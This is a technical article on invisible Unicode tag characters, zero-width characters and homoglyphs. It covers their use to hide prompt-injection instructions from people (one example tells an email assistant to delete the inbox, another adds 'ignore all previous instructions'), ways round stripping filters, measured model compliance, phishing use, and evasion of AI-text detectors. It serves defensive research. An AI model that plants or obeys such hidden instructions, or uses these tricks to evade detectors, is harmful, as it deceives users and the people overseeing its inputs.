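Suppose a spammer splits the word "prize" with an HTML tag that has no visible effect. A body rule can find the word because SpamAssassin has removed the tag. A rawbody rule can find the tag, but a simple search for "prize" will fail. If the spammer also encodes the message in base64, a full rule finds neither the word nor the tag, but it can still examine the encoding, which the other two rule types cannot do.

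Splitting a message into pieces can hide a pattern even when no characters are missing. A body rule cannot match a phrase that starts in one paragraph and ends in the next, so a rule writer has to write two rules and combine their results. For rawbody rules, the boundaries depend on the chunk size. SpamAssassin's documentation described these rules as working line by line until the developers corrected it in *Bug 6091*. Anyone who relied on the old description could have misjudged which patterns would match.

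## Invisible tag characters removed before inspection

Unicode includes tag characters, which are invisible copies of the printable ASCII characters. Each has the code point of its visible counterpart plus E0000 in base 16, so the tag version of a (U+0061) is U+E0061. Most software doesn't display them, but some language models read them as ordinary letters. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction to a model in an email or web page that looks harmless to people. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model should treat only as data.

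A filter can delete tag characters, but the result depends on which copy of the text it cleans. If it cleans only the copy that a detector reads, the model still receives the instruction hidden in those characters, just as the website behind ModSecurity still received the attack.

### What tag characters are for

The Unicode Consortium created these characters to mark the language of a piece of text. Its *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* describes this use as deprecated and recommends HTML or similar markup instead. Its code chart marks only the language tag itself, U+E0001, as deprecated, and emoji still use the others.

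Software encodes most national flags as two special letters that spell a country code. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, shows that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales work differently. England's flag looks like one symbol but consists of a black flag followed by six invisible characters: five tag letters that spell "gbeng" and a cancel tag that ends the sequence.

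In January 2024 the security researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow an instruction written in tag characters, according to Cisco. Cisco says this works because the tokenizer splits each tag character into a marker and the original letter. The split is possible because UTF-8 stores every tag character as four bytes, with the first two always the same and the last two identifying the letter. A tokenizer that has no token for the whole character may pass on these bytes separately, which gives the model a regular pattern to learn. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, thinks that models' training data contained tag characters. Some other tokenizers lose the characters, so their models never receive the hidden text.

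### The Reverse CAPTCHA tests

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often five models obeyed invisible instructions. He took 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a wrong answer. He wrote the instructions either in tag characters or in a binary code made from two zero-width characters.

Each encoding had four versions. The first gave the model no hint. The second named the code points in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and identified them as encoding a hidden instruction. The third gave the full decoding rules. The fourth gave the same rules, but added to the hidden text an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. A control version with no hidden text brought the total to 270 cases. Graves ran each case at least three times, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 answers.

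The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer. The two tool columns average over both encodings, and the two encoding columns average over both tool settings.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width code | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
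| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Tools made a large difference because a model could write a short program to convert the characters, but these averages include the cases with hints. Without hints or tools, no model followed the hidden instructions more than 1.1% of the time. With tools alone, the rates were between 0% and 11%. The rates were highest with both hints and tools. Claude Opus 4 then followed every instruction in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in the zero-width code and almost none in tag characters.

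Someone who only sends an email cannot add a hint to the system prompt, so the low figures better reflect an ordinary attack on an email assistant. Graves treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode when prompted. These matter more where an attacker can also write text that the model treats as guidance, such as a plugin description.

Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions was associated with lower compliance than the plain wording in Claude Opus 4 (23.9% against 32.0%) and GPT-5.2, but higher compliance in Claude Sonnet 4 (59.6% against 43.7%). The averages for the plain wording appear to include cases without hints, whereas the other wording always came with full decoding rules, so Sonnet's increase may be due to the hints. The drop for the other two models is more convincing, because they resisted more often despite having more help.

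### Newer models

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tested a tool that lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment, so that a chatbot adds a fixed phrase to its answer if a student pastes in the whole assignment. They tried each model 12 times and combined the results with public reports. They rated compliance as high, meaning the phrase appeared in every trial, for Claude versions 3 to 4, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and the largest Qwen3 model. The GPT-5 series never produced the phrase.

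The high rating for Claude seems to conflict with Graves's rates of 1.1% or less, but the hidden texts were quite different. The teachers' instruction asked for additions to the answer, which a model could make while still doing the visible task, whereas Graves's contradicted the visible question. The researchers also used ordinary chat products for Claude, to which a company can add tools or filters, while Graves connected to the models directly. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

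When Aiersilan and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden instruction in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react, probably because OpenAI removes the characters before the model receives them. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarized them and said it had not acted on them.

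The researchers also added visible warnings to the assignments. A sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in the pasted text, or to treat it as data, reduced compliance with the hidden text to at most one trial per model. A request to add no reminders or extra lines had almost no effect on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still followed the hidden text in 11 of 12 trials, but it worked every time on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Because the samples are small and companies can change their filters without notice, the researchers recommend testing again before relying on any of the results.

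### Where to strip the characters

In an example from AWS, an assistant summarizes a user's email, and an attacker sends an ordinary-looking message with a hidden instruction to delete the inbox. The table compares three ways of handling the message.

| Arrangement | What the detector reads | What the model receives | What an investigator can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip only the detector's copy | The visible message | The message and the hidden instruction | The instruction, if the system stored the model's input; a log of the detector's input shows only the visible message |
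| Strip every copy on arrival | The visible message | The visible message | No trace of the instruction, unless another system kept the original |
| Check and log the raw text, then strip | The message and the tag characters | The visible message | The full instruction, who sent it and how often similar ones arrived |

In the first arrangement, the detector passes the message and the assistant may delete the inbox. Even if the system stored the model's input, an investigator could easily miss the instruction. A Language Log post includes the blog's name written in tag characters between two square brackets. The author's browser displayed only the brackets, but a script that printed each code point listed 12 invisible characters between them. A log viewer can also hide these characters, so it should display them as codes.

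The record of the model's tool use may also help detect an attack. Graves found that models with tools usually wrote explicit decoding code before they obeyed the hidden instructions, and he suggests flagging such code as suspicious.

Stripping the tag characters from every copy of the text on arrival protects the assistant from the hidden instruction, but nobody learns that someone sent it. The attacker can try other methods without raising suspicion, and a model like Claude Opus 5 cannot warn the user.

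*ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for systems that screen job applications, deletes format characters before it searches the text for instructions. It replaces each instruction it finds with a marker, which makes the removal "auditable rather than silent". Tag characters are format characters, so an instruction written in them is deleted before the search and leaves no marker. A recruiter would not see that the applicant had tried to include it.

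Apps and websites can also remove tag characters before a message reaches the system. Aiersilan and colleagues found that the characters survived in Word, Google Docs, Slack and the email services they tested, but that X removed them from posts and some versions of Apple Notes also removed them. A copy of a post on X therefore cannot show whether its author included hidden text in tag characters.

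### A phishing campaign that left tag characters

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft searched the raw text of emails for tag characters that might hide instructions to AI systems. The first version of the search matched any tag character, so it kept returning the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. After the researchers excluded those, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and people studying the technique.

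The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Most came from about 150 sender domains with financial names, and high volumes continued on weekdays until mid-May. In the messages that the researchers sampled, the senders had put a single tag character inside words such as "funding" so that a keyword rule would not match them. The sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI.

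More than 99% of the messages triggered other defences, such as checks on the sender's reputation, so Microsoft did not need the tag characters to block most of them. But the characters helped the researchers find this phase of the campaign and connect it to phishing that another security company had already reported. If Microsoft had stripped the characters from every copy on arrival, the search would have had nothing to match.

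Microsoft recommends stripping tag characters before applying keyword rules and also treating their presence as a strong sign of abuse. A system can do both only if it checks for the characters before deleting them, or keeps a copy of the original text. Customers cannot repeat the search for tag characters with Microsoft's published queries, because the table those queries search does not include the body of the email. The queries look for the campaign's sender names and mailing infrastructure instead.

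A system that checks raw text for tag characters still has to run its keyword rules on the stripped text, after the last deletion. Otherwise, a cleaning step after the check can create a forbidden word, as with the Kelvin sign in "kitten". A 2014 Unicode Consortium draft of UTR #36 gives the example of "delete" written with an extra character that a later program removes.

A threshold for the raw check can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. Cisco published a detection rule that requires more than ten matches, because a hidden instruction usually needs many characters. Two English flags contain 12 tag characters, six each, and would trigger the rule. A phishing email with one tag character in each of ten or fewer words would pass. Excluding the exact flag sequences, as Microsoft did, solves both problems.

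### How deletion can create a new tag character

Java stores text in 16-bit units, so a character above U+FFFF, such as a tag character, takes two units, a high surrogate and a low surrogate. AWS shows how this can defeat a filter, often recommended online, that deletes tag characters in a single pass.

The attacker puts one tag character between the two halves of another. The separated halves do not form a character. When the filter deletes the character between them, the halves join to form a new tag character in the output, after the filter has finished checking.

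A smaller error is that the filter's comparisons leave out the first and last code points of the range, so it never deletes the cancel tag.

AWS's corrected Java code also deletes orphaned surrogates, the halves that have no partner, and repeats the process until a pass changes nothing. A filter that deletes only complete tag characters has to repeat, because each deletion may bring two halves together to form a new tag character. A filter that also deletes the orphans needs only one pass, since it leaves no halves to join, so the repetition in AWS's code is only an extra check.

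But the corrected code also deletes legitimate characters, because it cuts each code point to its last 16 bits before testing whether it is a surrogate. U+1D800, a hand symbol in a script for writing sign languages, becomes D800, the first surrogate, so the filter deletes it. The filter also deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. Everyday letters and emoji survive because their last 16 bits fall outside the surrogate range. Testing the whole code point would fix the error.

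AWS's Python sample tests the whole code point. Python treats a string as a sequence of code points and does not join separate surrogates, so the sample needs only one pass. It also deletes unpaired surrogates, because some models can reconstruct a tag character from two adjacent ones. As printed, the sample will not run because it contains a Java-style comment.

A filter could instead replace each tag character with a visible symbol. UTR #36 recommends replacing malformed text with U+FFFD, the standard replacement character, because deletion can join pieces that were separate. In the Java example, the symbol would keep the outer halves apart and show a reader that something was missing. But a keyword rule would still miss "funding", because the symbol would split the word. Replacement therefore suits the model's copy better than the copy that keyword rules read.

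As an alternative to cleaning, AWS suggests blocking any message that contains tag characters and gives settings for its own filtering service. One group of five examples in the settings is meant to represent tag characters as surrogate pairs, but the pairs encode variation selectors. Anyone who copies the settings should correct these examples and then test whether the service blocks messages with the English, Scottish or Welsh flag.

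### What stripping costs legitimate text

Removing only tag characters does little damage. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags, and a filter can prevent this by keeping those three sequences.

Removing zero-width characters is riskier. It affects many South Asian scripts, as well as the Persian words and joined emoji mentioned earlier. In these scripts, a mark called a virama suppresses the vowel that normally follows a consonant, and the consonant may then merge with the next one. As the Unicode Consortium explains, a zero-width joiner after the virama indicates a shortened form of the consonant, while a zero-width non-joiner usually keeps the virama visible. Without these characters, the reader may see different letter shapes from those the writer chose.

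*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, describes a sanitizer that removes both joiners from untrusted text, which would damage Persian, some South Asian text and many emoji. Yet none of the sanitizer's five steps removes tag characters, so a hidden instruction like those Graves tested could still reach the model. The last step also inserts a zero-width character before lines that open or close a code block. A manipulation detector that runs after the sanitizer could mistake this character for evidence of an attack.

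Graves recommends searching for the patterns that hidden messages produce instead of removing all zero-width characters. His binary code needs eight zero-width characters for each hidden letter, so a 12-character instruction takes 96 in a row. Legitimate joiners usually appear singly, and the longest sequence in the Unicode Consortium's examples has three. A filter could delete long runs and leave isolated joiners alone. But it would miss single zero-width characters used to split keywords, so the keyword rules would still need a separate copy of the text with all zero-width characters removed.

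## Replacing look-alike letters before AI-text detection

Someone passing off a chatbot's essay as their own can try to evade an AI-text detector by replacing some letters with homoglyphs or inserting zero-width characters. The essay looks the same to a teacher, but the detector receives different code points. Cleaning the essay first reverses most of the effect on the detector's score, but it also removes the evidence that someone altered the text.

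### How altered characters change the score

Many AI-text detectors need no training. They run the text through an existing language model and measure how predictable each token is, because language models tend to write predictable text. The simplest kind, log-likelihood, averages the log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens. Binoculars, a more accurate detector, divides the text's average surprise under one model by the average surprise of a second, related model's predictions under the first. A low ratio suggests machine text. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine writing.

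*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) measures how many extra tokens unusual characters create in texts from RAID, a public collection of human and machine writing. Machine texts with look-alike letters averaged 489 tokens before cleaning and 327 after. Those with zero-width characters averaged 506 before and 279 after.

The researchers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Binoculars then caught 75.5% of unaltered machine texts, but only 3 of the 98 texts with homoglyphs or zero-width characters. Cleaning raised that to 58. Binoculars wrongly flagged seven of 7,521 human texts both with and without cleaning.

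### Why researchers need to alter human text too

Most tests of this kind alter the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human texts. But human writing also passes through grammar checkers, formatting tools and websites that may change its characters. Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore altered both the human and machine texts in *Attacking Only Half the Data*.

They took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts, all in English, from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They used each RAID text in its original form and with eleven alterations. DetectRL has six alterations, to which they added RAID's zero-width insertion. Seven of their nine detectors relied on a language model's predictions, and the other two were trained classifiers. For each detector, they used half of the unaltered human texts to set a threshold that would flag 1% of them, and the other half to check it.

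They calculated AUROC in two ways. The usual one-sided figure compares altered machine texts with unaltered human texts. Their two-sided figure compares altered machine texts with human texts that have the same alteration.

Adding zero-width characters to only the machine texts raised the AUROC of log-likelihood from 0.752 to 0.996, because the detector was mostly separating texts with zero-width characters from texts without them. When both the human and machine texts contained the characters, the AUROC was 0.576, not much better than guessing. The table shows the results for five of the detectors on RAID.

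| Detector | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, machine texts altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered machine texts flagged | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 22% | 10% |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

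At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, log-likelihood flagged 98% of the altered ones. On DetectRL it flagged all 1,440.

Shill and Nandi also measured how far the insertion moved the scores, using the gap between the average scores of human and machine text as the unit. Human text moved 2.3 units towards the AI end of the scale and machine text moved 1.4. If unaltered human text averages 0 and unaltered machine text averages 1, altered human text averages 2.3 and altered machine text 2.4, so both score far above ordinary machine text and almost the same as each other.

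The likely reason is repetition. RAID inserts zero-width characters so densely that the altered texts share no three-character sequences with the originals. When these characters appear every few tokens, a language model probably soon assigns a high probability to the next one, which raises the average.

The trained classifiers behaved differently. RoBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.02, meaning nearly every altered machine text scored below nearly every unaltered human one, so the attack hid machine text from it. RADAR's one-sided AUROC rose to 0.96, but it caught no altered machine texts. These texts scored higher than most human texts, but none reached the detection threshold, which only the top 1% of human texts exceed.

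Across both collections, one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration, and 31 of these increases were statistically significant. None of them was a significant increase in the two-sided comparison.

A detector that is more accurate on unaltered texts can wrongly flag more human texts once they are altered. For Fast-DetectGPT, another detector based on predictions, switching from GPT-Neo to a pair of larger Falcon models raised AUROC on unaltered RAID texts from 0.828 to 0.854. On texts with zero-width characters, the same switch raised the share of human texts it flagged from 2% to 99.9%.

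These rates describe an extreme case, since few honest writers have an essay full of zero-width characters. Shill and Nandi did not test texts with only a few of them, which would presumably move the scores less. But someone could insert the characters throughout another person's text to get it flagged, and the author would not see them.

Binoculars caught 80% of the machine texts with zero-width characters in Shill and Nandi's study but only 2% in the one by Cui and colleagues, although both used the same Falcon models and texts from RAID. Different thresholds probably explain most of the difference. Shill and Nandi flagged any text with a ratio below 0.869, while Cui and colleagues used a stricter threshold near 0.80. Machine texts with zero-width characters averaged 0.85 in the study by Cui and colleagues, which counts as machine writing under the first threshold and human writing under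 the second. The same alteration can therefore cause false accusations at one threshold and hide machine text at another.

### What each cleaning step restores

Shill and Nandi's cleaning procedure deletes zero-width characters, replaces homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and then applies NFKC. They cleaned the altered texts and scored them again with the same thresholds.

Deleting the zero-width characters restored 97% of the affected texts exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original. Every detector returned to its normal detection rate, and the share of human texts that the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged fell from 98.5% to 1.0%.

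Replacing homoglyphs brought detection on RAID back to between 86% and 104% of its normal level, depending on the detector. RADAR caught slightly more of the cleaned texts than of the originals. The replacements restored only 31% of the texts exactly, mainly because RAID replaces the capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, and the table includes only the Greek one. On DetectRL, detection recovered to between 16% and 91%, because that collection's homoglyph attack also replaces words.

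In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) put about 60 homoglyphs into each machine-generated text, and 41% of the texts escaped a RoBERTa-based detector. NFKC normalization alone did not change this rate, but replacing letters using a table of look-alikes reduced it to 2%. This is good evidence that the table reversed the substitutions. However, they altered only machine-generated texts, and the detector wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts at its default threshold, so it would still be unsafe to use on academic writing.

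Another alteration in RAID adds extra spaces between words. Collapsing these spaces raised detection from between 0% and 92% of its normal level to between 90% and 100%. With this step, the RoBERTa classifier also flagged more unaltered human texts, although Shill and Nandi say the step has no downside.

Cleaning cannot reverse word substitutions because the procedure has no record of the original words. RAID's synonym attack, which replaces about a fifth of the words, reduced the share of machine texts that Binoculars detected from 74% to 30%. It affected the trained classifiers less, though RADAR's detection rate still fell from 24% to 16%. The synonyms did not lead to human text being flagged as machine-written, because they make both human and machine text less predictable, which moves their scores towards the human end.

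All these results concern cleaning a text just before a detector scores it. Cleaning the detector's training data, by contrast, can remove the attack examples it should learn from, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports.

### Why a larger table did worse

UTS #39 has a much longer list of look-alikes. Shill and Nandi counted 1,861 entries that lead to an ASCII character and compared this full list with their own 47 pairs.

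| Measure | 47 pairs | Full UTS #39 list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Substituted characters removed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Unaltered texts changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Unaltered texts changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Homoglyph detection after cleaning, RAID | 86–104% of normal | 80–105% of normal |
| Detectors that flagged more unaltered human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

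On DetectRL, the full list removed far more of the substituted characters than the short table did. On RAID, it removed almost no additional ones, because Shill and Nandi had chosen the short table's pairs to match the homoglyphs that RAID uses. The full list also changed 330 of the 2,160 unaltered RAID texts, compared with 60 for the short table.

With the full list, four detectors recovered less of their normal detection level than with the short table, three recovered slightly more and two did equally well. RoBERTa lost the most, dropping from 94% to 81% of its normal level. The stronger argument against the full list is that it led four detectors, including Binoculars, to flag more unaltered human texts. That count includes any increase, however small.

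The errors occur because the list merges characters that look alike. If an attacker replaces the capital I in "In" with a look-alike, the list turns it into a small l, and the detector receives "ln". The list can also change ordinary characters. It maps 1 to l and, as paultendo points out, a plain 0 to a capital O, so a program that applied every entry would turn "In 2010" into "ln 2OlO". Shill and Nandi probably left ordinary characters alone, since otherwise the list would have changed far more than 15% of the texts.

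The list also merges more characters than a direct comparison of shapes would. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the Unicode Consortium treats the first and third as look-alikes too. It acknowledges that this simple method can make the test "overly inclusive". The extra matches matter less in the comparisons the list was made for, and the Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

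Shill and Nandi recommend a table that matches the attacks an operator expects. The operator then has to keep the table up to date, and the 61.8% on DetectRL shows how much a table can miss when an attacker chooses different characters.

### Using a language model to undo homoglyphs

Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, tried to avoid fixed tables. In a collection of offensive tweets, they found that new homoglyphs appeared every year from 2009 to 2022. They gave two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a few examples and asked them to restore the Latin letters.

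In the direct method, the model decided which characters to replace. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a mark such as an underscore, and the model filled in the gaps. The researchers tested both methods on 28,746 tweets into which they had inserted misspellings from real offensive tweets, and on 700 real tweets that people had corrected by hand. The table gives the average similarity to the correct text, where identical texts score 1.

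| Method | Tweets with inserted homoglyphs | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No cleaning | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The direct method did better with both models. The indirect method discards the shape of each homoglyph, so the model received only a row of underscores for words made up entirely of homoglyphs.

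GPT-4o-mini clearly beat the conventional tools, but Cooper and colleagues did not compare it with a table of look-alikes. Unidecode, the best conventional tool in the test, converts letters mainly by sound. It turns the Cyrillic letter that looks like c into s because it makes an s sound in Russian. A table like Shill and Nandi's would have been a harder test for the language models.

The researchers also ran four hate-speech classifiers on the 700 real tweets. They measured F1, which combines the share of hateful tweets that a classifier finds with the share of tweets it flags that are hateful. Without cleaning, F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.52. After direct cleaning by GPT-4o-mini, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.69, within 0.02 of the result for the hand-corrected tweets in every case.

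Some of the models' errors would matter a lot to a content filter. Both models sometimes censored swear words while restoring them. In one tweet, a single homoglyph stood for the c in a swear word, and Llama replaced most of the word with asterisks. A hate-speech classifier that reads the cleaned tweet then lacks the word it needs. Llama also refused some requests, probably because of its safety training. With one set of examples, it refused 95.1% of the tweets.

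Cooper and colleagues did not test AI-text detectors, where using a language model to replace homoglyphs carries an extra risk. If the model changes more than the homoglyphs, it adds its own word choices to the text, and the detector measures those choices. Shill and Nandi tested a much heavier form of rewriting, in which a model paraphrased each text five times before Fast-DetectGPT scored it. On 100 human and 100 machine texts, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Restoring single letters should do less harm, but an operator would need to check that the model had changed nothing else.

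### Authorship and tampering are separate questions

As with lowercased spam, a manipulation detector cannot detect the manipulation once cleaning has restored the original text exactly. A mixed-script test would still flag the Cyrillic capital I, but only because Shill and Nandi's table does not replace it.

A review site that wants to limit machine-written posts mainly needs to know whether a person or a machine wrote each one, so it should score the cleaned text. Otherwise it may miss disguised machine posts or flag people whose text picked up invisible characters. A university that suspects a student of evading its checks also needs to know whether someone altered the characters, and only the raw text can show that. The university can compare the raw and cleaned copies to see what changed.

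Whether a text is AI-generated and whether it contains homoglyphs are separate questions. One student may copy a chatbot's essay without altering any characters, while another may put homoglyphs into a passage copied from a human author so that plagiarism software will not match it with the source.

Plagiarism software already handles text comparison and the flagging of suspicious characters separately. Turnitin's *Integrity Flags in the new, enhanced Similarity Report* explains that the software changes look-alike characters back to the letters they replaced before it compares an essay with other texts. It also marks the replaced characters for a reviewer to examine, along with hidden text, such as white letters on a white page. Turnitin cautions that a flag does not necessarily indicate a problem.

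*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) describes TELL, a detector that explains its verdicts. For one machine-written English text full of Cyrillic, Greek and accented letters, TELL gave an 86% probability of AI and pointed to the mixed alphabets. Pangram, another detector, rated the same text 100% human. TELL was right, and its explanation would help a reviewer notice the disguise. But the odd letters are evidence of tampering, which is easy to confuse with evidence of AI authorship. A person could have put the same letters into human writing. If the system had replaced them first, TELL would have had to judge the text by its wording alone.

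Human writing can contain look-alike letters too. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), an evaluation of AI-text detectors for Kazakh, found homoglyphs in 5.2% of human passages and concluded that flagging them was not a remedy. Treating every homoglyph as proof of cheating would lead to false accusations against the people who wrote those passages.

The University of Reading's *turnitin lti hidden text flags in similarity reports* tells staff that unusual formatting or a student's own PowerPoint fonts can trigger Turnitin's flags. It suggests that markers consider whether the writing matches the student's other work. Students cannot see the flags in their own reports, so a marker who raises the matter may have to show the flags to the student.

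## Cleaning the training data removes the attack examples

Developers can clean text when they build a classifier's training data and again at inference, when the trained classifier scores a new text. They may do both so that the classifier scores the same kind of text it learned from. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues varied the two steps separately for a detector of AI-written text. On RAID, cleaning new texts improved detection in every comparison. Cleaning the training data reduced detection, mainly because it turned the examples of homoglyph and zero-width attacks back into ordinary text.

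### How the examples disappear

About a third of the training data came from *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which contains an original and eleven altered versions of each text. Its homoglyph attack replaces every letter for which a look-alike was available, and its zero-width attack puts U+200B before and after every visible character. Most of the other attacks change less of the text. For example, one adds spaces in a fifth of the gaps between tokens, and another deletes half of the articles ("a", "an" and "the").

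The cleaning procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* replaces homoglyphs using a lookup table, converts curly quotes and dashes to ASCII, removes accents, deletes format characters and collapses white space. Developers usually also deduplicate a training corpus, keeping only one copy of each text. The table shows how cleaning and deduplication affect five versions of a sentence.

| Version of "The cat sat on the mat" | After normalization | After deduplication |
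|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Kept |
| Cyrillic letter for each a | Same as the original | Deleted |
| Zero-width spaces between letters | Same as the original | Deleted |
| Extra spaces between words | Same as the original | Deleted |
| "The cat sat on the rug" | Unchanged | Kept |

Mady and colleagues measured the loss on a matched sample of 1,892 RAID texts. All were distinct in raw form, but normalization turned 669 of them (35.4%) into duplicates, leaving 1,223 distinct texts.

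The researchers attribute this to the three attacks in the table, but three of the twelve versions would account for only 25%. A fourth attack, which inserts blank lines between sentences, probably explains most of the difference, because collapsing white space would normally remove those lines too. Including it makes four of the twelve versions, or 33%.

Normalization alone removes the attack examples. Without deduplication, the sample would still have 1,892 rows, but the rows that once contained homoglyphs or zero-width characters would duplicate the originals.

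### Eight versions of one detector

The researchers trained their classifier on either raw or normalized text and gave it either raw or normalized text at inference. They tested each of the four combinations with and without a set of handcrafted features, for a total of eight versions. The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft language model that developers often adapt for classification. The raw training corpus had about 1.55 million texts, half written by humans and half by machines.

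They submitted all eight versions to RAID's hidden test, whose labels the organizers keep secret. The test has 200 human articles from each of eight domains, such as news and poetry, and the machine texts generated to match them (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*). That makes 56,000 texts, or 672,000 counting all twelve versions of each. The test uses each domain's human texts to set a separate threshold for that domain.

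These are the results without handcrafted features.

| Training text | Text at inference | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR, unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 99.01% | 96.57% | 96.98% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 98.50% | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Raw | Raw | 98.39% | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Normalized | Raw | 86.14% | 79.48% | 95.28% |

Three of the four combinations give similar results. The classifier trained on normalized text does badly only when it scores raw text, though it still detects unaltered texts well, as the last column shows.

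Normalizing text at inference and training on raw text largely substitute for each other. Normalizing at inference adds 15.04 percentage points if the classifier was trained on normalized text, but only 2.79 if it was trained on raw text. Training on raw text adds 14.30 points if the classifier scores raw text, but only 2.05 if it scores normalized text.

An earlier version of the study missed this and overstated the benefit of cleaning at inference. It found a gap of about 13 points between detection with and without that cleaning, but the researchers had normalized the training data in both cases, so much of the gap came from the mismatch between training and inference. Any test that switches off a cleaning step only at inference can have the same problem.

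### Which attacks caused the difference

The next table shows the TPR at 1% FPR for some of the attacks, again without handcrafted features. Each column heading lists the training text first and the inference text second.

| Attack | Normalized, raw | Normalized, normalized | Raw, raw | Raw, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Homoglyphs | 11.0% | 95.4% | 85.8% | 97.0% |
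| Zero-width spaces | 1.1% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 97.0% |
| Extra spaces | 95.3% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Synonyms | 93.3% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Paraphrase | 82.8% | 83.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |

Homoglyphs and zero-width spaces account for nearly all of the loss in detection. In the first column, detection falls by about 84 points for one and 94 for the other. Averaged over twelve equally large groups of texts, these two drops make up about 15 of the 15.8 points lost to all attacks.

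The abstract of *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that detection of these two attacks rose from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%. However, the lower rates come from a classifier trained on normalized text, while the 96.98% comes from one trained on raw text. Cleaning the input raised the first classifier's detection rate for both attacks to 95.4%, the same as for unaltered text.

Cleaning also removed the examples of extra spaces from the classifier's training data, but this didn't hurt its performance, even on raw input. DeBERTa's tokenizer probably discards extra spaces itself. Homoglyphs, by contrast, made the tokenizer produce about four times as many tokens. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so it may miss the later part of a text altered with homoglyphs.

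Other detectors show the same pattern at inference. Mady and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT, which has no trained classifier, on raw and normalized texts. Normalization raised its AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 for homoglyphs, while the other ten groups changed by at most 0.025. Cui and colleagues found that normalization improved Binoculars' detection under the same two attacks and left it unchanged under the rest.

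A competition on the same hidden test offers a rough comparison with independently built detectors. Dugan and colleagues report that Pangram normalized all incoming text. They do not list Leidos, which tied for first place, among the teams that used preprocessing. At 5% FPR, Pangram caught 99.3% of the texts with zero-width spaces, and the best Leidos entry caught 92.7%. Pangram did worse on homoglyphs, catching 91.9% compared with 97.3% for Leidos. Its normalization may have missed some look-alike characters, but the two detectors also differed in their models and training data.

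### Why raw training and normalized input work together

A mismatch in normalization between training and inference does harm only when the classifier is trained on normalized text and then run on raw text. Normalization removes words full of Cyrillic letters from the training data, so the classifier has no examples of raw attacks to learn from. A classifier trained on raw text learns from both the original and the altered articles, so when normalization turns an altered text back into the original at inference, the result resembles text it was trained on.

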